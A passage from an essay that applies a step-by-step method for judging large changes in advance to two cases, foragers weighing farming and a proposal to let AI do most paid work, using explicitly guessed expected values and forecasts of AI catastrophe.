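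Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A lab could therefore stay below the limit while making its models much more capable, and the limit might push labs to do so.

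If Kaplan is right, a limit based on perplexity alone could resemble the study that lets through 60% of bad changes. Staged limits can still be a good idea, but they need a measure that rises with the danger and someone with the power to stop a lab that reaches a limit.

### Farming, judged beforehand

Imagine a band of foragers in the Middle East about 12,000 years ago. They already gather wild wheat and barley, and some of them suggest sowing the grain and living beside it all year. Nobody in the band has heard of a king, a smallpox epidemic or a vaccine.

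For step 1, the obvious baseline is the life they have now, and they care about themselves, their children and their grandchildren. Step 4 doesn't apply, because they have no way to imagine the best feasible future and so can't compare farming with it.

A way of life chosen at random would probably kill them, but this one isn't random, because they would be growing plants they already eat in places where those plants already grow (step 2). Sowing one patch is also a small change, whereas living on crops alone would alter their diet, work, housing and neighbours all at once (step 3). The only aim is a more reliable food supply, so their health and freedom could easily get worse.

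The band has no earlier transformation to learn from, but it has some evidence for step 6. People in parts of the region had lived in permanent villages for many centuries before anyone farmed, and the band could ask villagers how often they fell ill or quarrelled. For step 7, those villages are a fair guide to the effects of crowding, but not to diseases from herds or to life under a state. For step 8, a member who dislikes settling down could apply the reversal test by asking whether moving camp more often than now would also be bad and, if so, why the present amount of moving is best.

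That leaves step 5, how well the band could correct a mistake. At first they could correct it easily, because they would still know how to hunt and gather. But settled people tend to have more children. If a village grew by 0.5% a year, it would double in about 140 years, and foraging might then no longer feed everyone. The growth rate is a guess, and the band could have learned it only by watching villages for several generations.

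Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that living on crops would be 1 point worse than foraging and a 30% chance that it would be 1.5 points better. All these numbers are guesses. If they could never go back to foraging, the expected value of switching would be −0.7 + 0.45 = −0.25. If they could go back with a loss of 0.2 points, it would be −0.14 + 0.45 = +0.31. So for step 9, they should sow a patch and see how it goes while they keep foraging.

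This verdict depends on Step 5. The trial is worthwhile unless the chance of a worse life is above 88%, so the odds could be quite wrong without changing the answer. A permanent commitment is worthwhile only if that chance is below 60%. This threshold is close enough to 70% that a slightly more hopeful band could reasonably have disagreed.

Following this advice might still have led to everything that farming later brought. Each generation could have planted a little more than the last, and each step could have been easy to reverse, until there were too many people for anyone to go back. Piecemeal engineering can't reliably prevent this unless somebody also keeps track of where the steps are leading. A band that refused to farm also couldn't stop its neighbours from farming. The neighbours' numbers would grow, and within some generations the band's descendants might have to choose between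 farming and being pushed onto worse land.

### An economy in which AI does most of the work

The second case is a proposal to let AI take over most paid work within about twenty years. The baseline is again the present, and the standpoint is that of everyone alive now and their children (step 1). This standpoint leaves out animals and any AI systems that can feel, and including them could change the result in either direction.

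We can learn little here from counting possible economies, because firms, voters and governments would all push the change in particular directions (step 2). The change is very large, since it affects wages, taxes, schools and armies together. Its aim is mixed (step 3). Firms would try to make what customers want, which helps people as long as they have money to spend. Step 4 matters only to someone who also wants a near-best future, and that person should worry most about a small group gaining permanent control.

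People would notice many of the problems quickly, such as job losses (step 5), but correcting them would get harder each year. If hospitals and power companies stopped training people for twenty years, hardly anyone would know how to run them without AI. This is much like the growth of the farming village, except that it could happen within one lifetime.

The record since 1950 gives reason for optimism about people's lives, but the first decades of industrialisation give much less (step 6). In step 7, the forecaster asks whether the causes of past gains would still operate. If gradual disempowerment took away people's bargaining power, we could infer little from the good record about what came next.

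We can also check for bias by imagining that cheap foreign workers, instead of machines, did all the jobs and most of the profits went to a few owners (step 8). Someone who would object to this too is probably worried about income and power rather than machines.

For step 9, suppose that shared prosperity is worth +5 compared with the present. A future in which most people are comfortable but depend on a small elite is worth −2, and a catastrophe that ends civilisation is worth −100. If people keep their bargaining power, shared prosperity is four times as likely as dependence. If they lose it, those odds are reversed. These numbers are guesses. For the chance of catastrophe, the table uses the median forecasts of the sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned group (20%) in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, with 2% as a value in between. Those forecasts were about AI in general up to 2100,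 so applying them to this proposal is also a guess.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if people keep their bargaining power | Expected value if they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| 2% | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| 20% | −17.1 | −20.5 |

This verdict depends on Step 7, which determines which column applies. Step 7 also explains much of the gap between the top and bottom rows, because the two groups of forecasters started from different reference classes. If people keep their power, the proposal is worth accepting as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 3.5%. If they lose it, the result is negative even with the sceptics' forecast.

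Different ratings in step 1 can change part of this result. Someone who cares mostly about income might rate comfortable dependence at +1 instead of −2. The top right-hand figure then becomes +1.7, and that person should accept the proposal if the sceptics are right about catastrophe. No rating of dependence that seems reasonable would make the proposal worth accepting in the bottom row.

On these inputs, a government shouldn't agree to the whole proposal now, but it could accept many parts of it. Bostrom's point about the harm done by delay applies strongly to medical research, where AI could save lives without replacing most of the world's workers, but very weakly to replacing police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an unjust order. A government could let AI handle routine office work in some regions while hospitals and power companies keep enough trained staff to take over again.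 Before wages became a small part of most people's income, it could also give citizens an ownership stake in AI companies that later governments would find hard to take away. Each of these measures makes the outcomes in the left-hand column more likely, but none does much to reduce a 20% chance of catastrophe, which only better evidence about the safety of the AI systems could lower.
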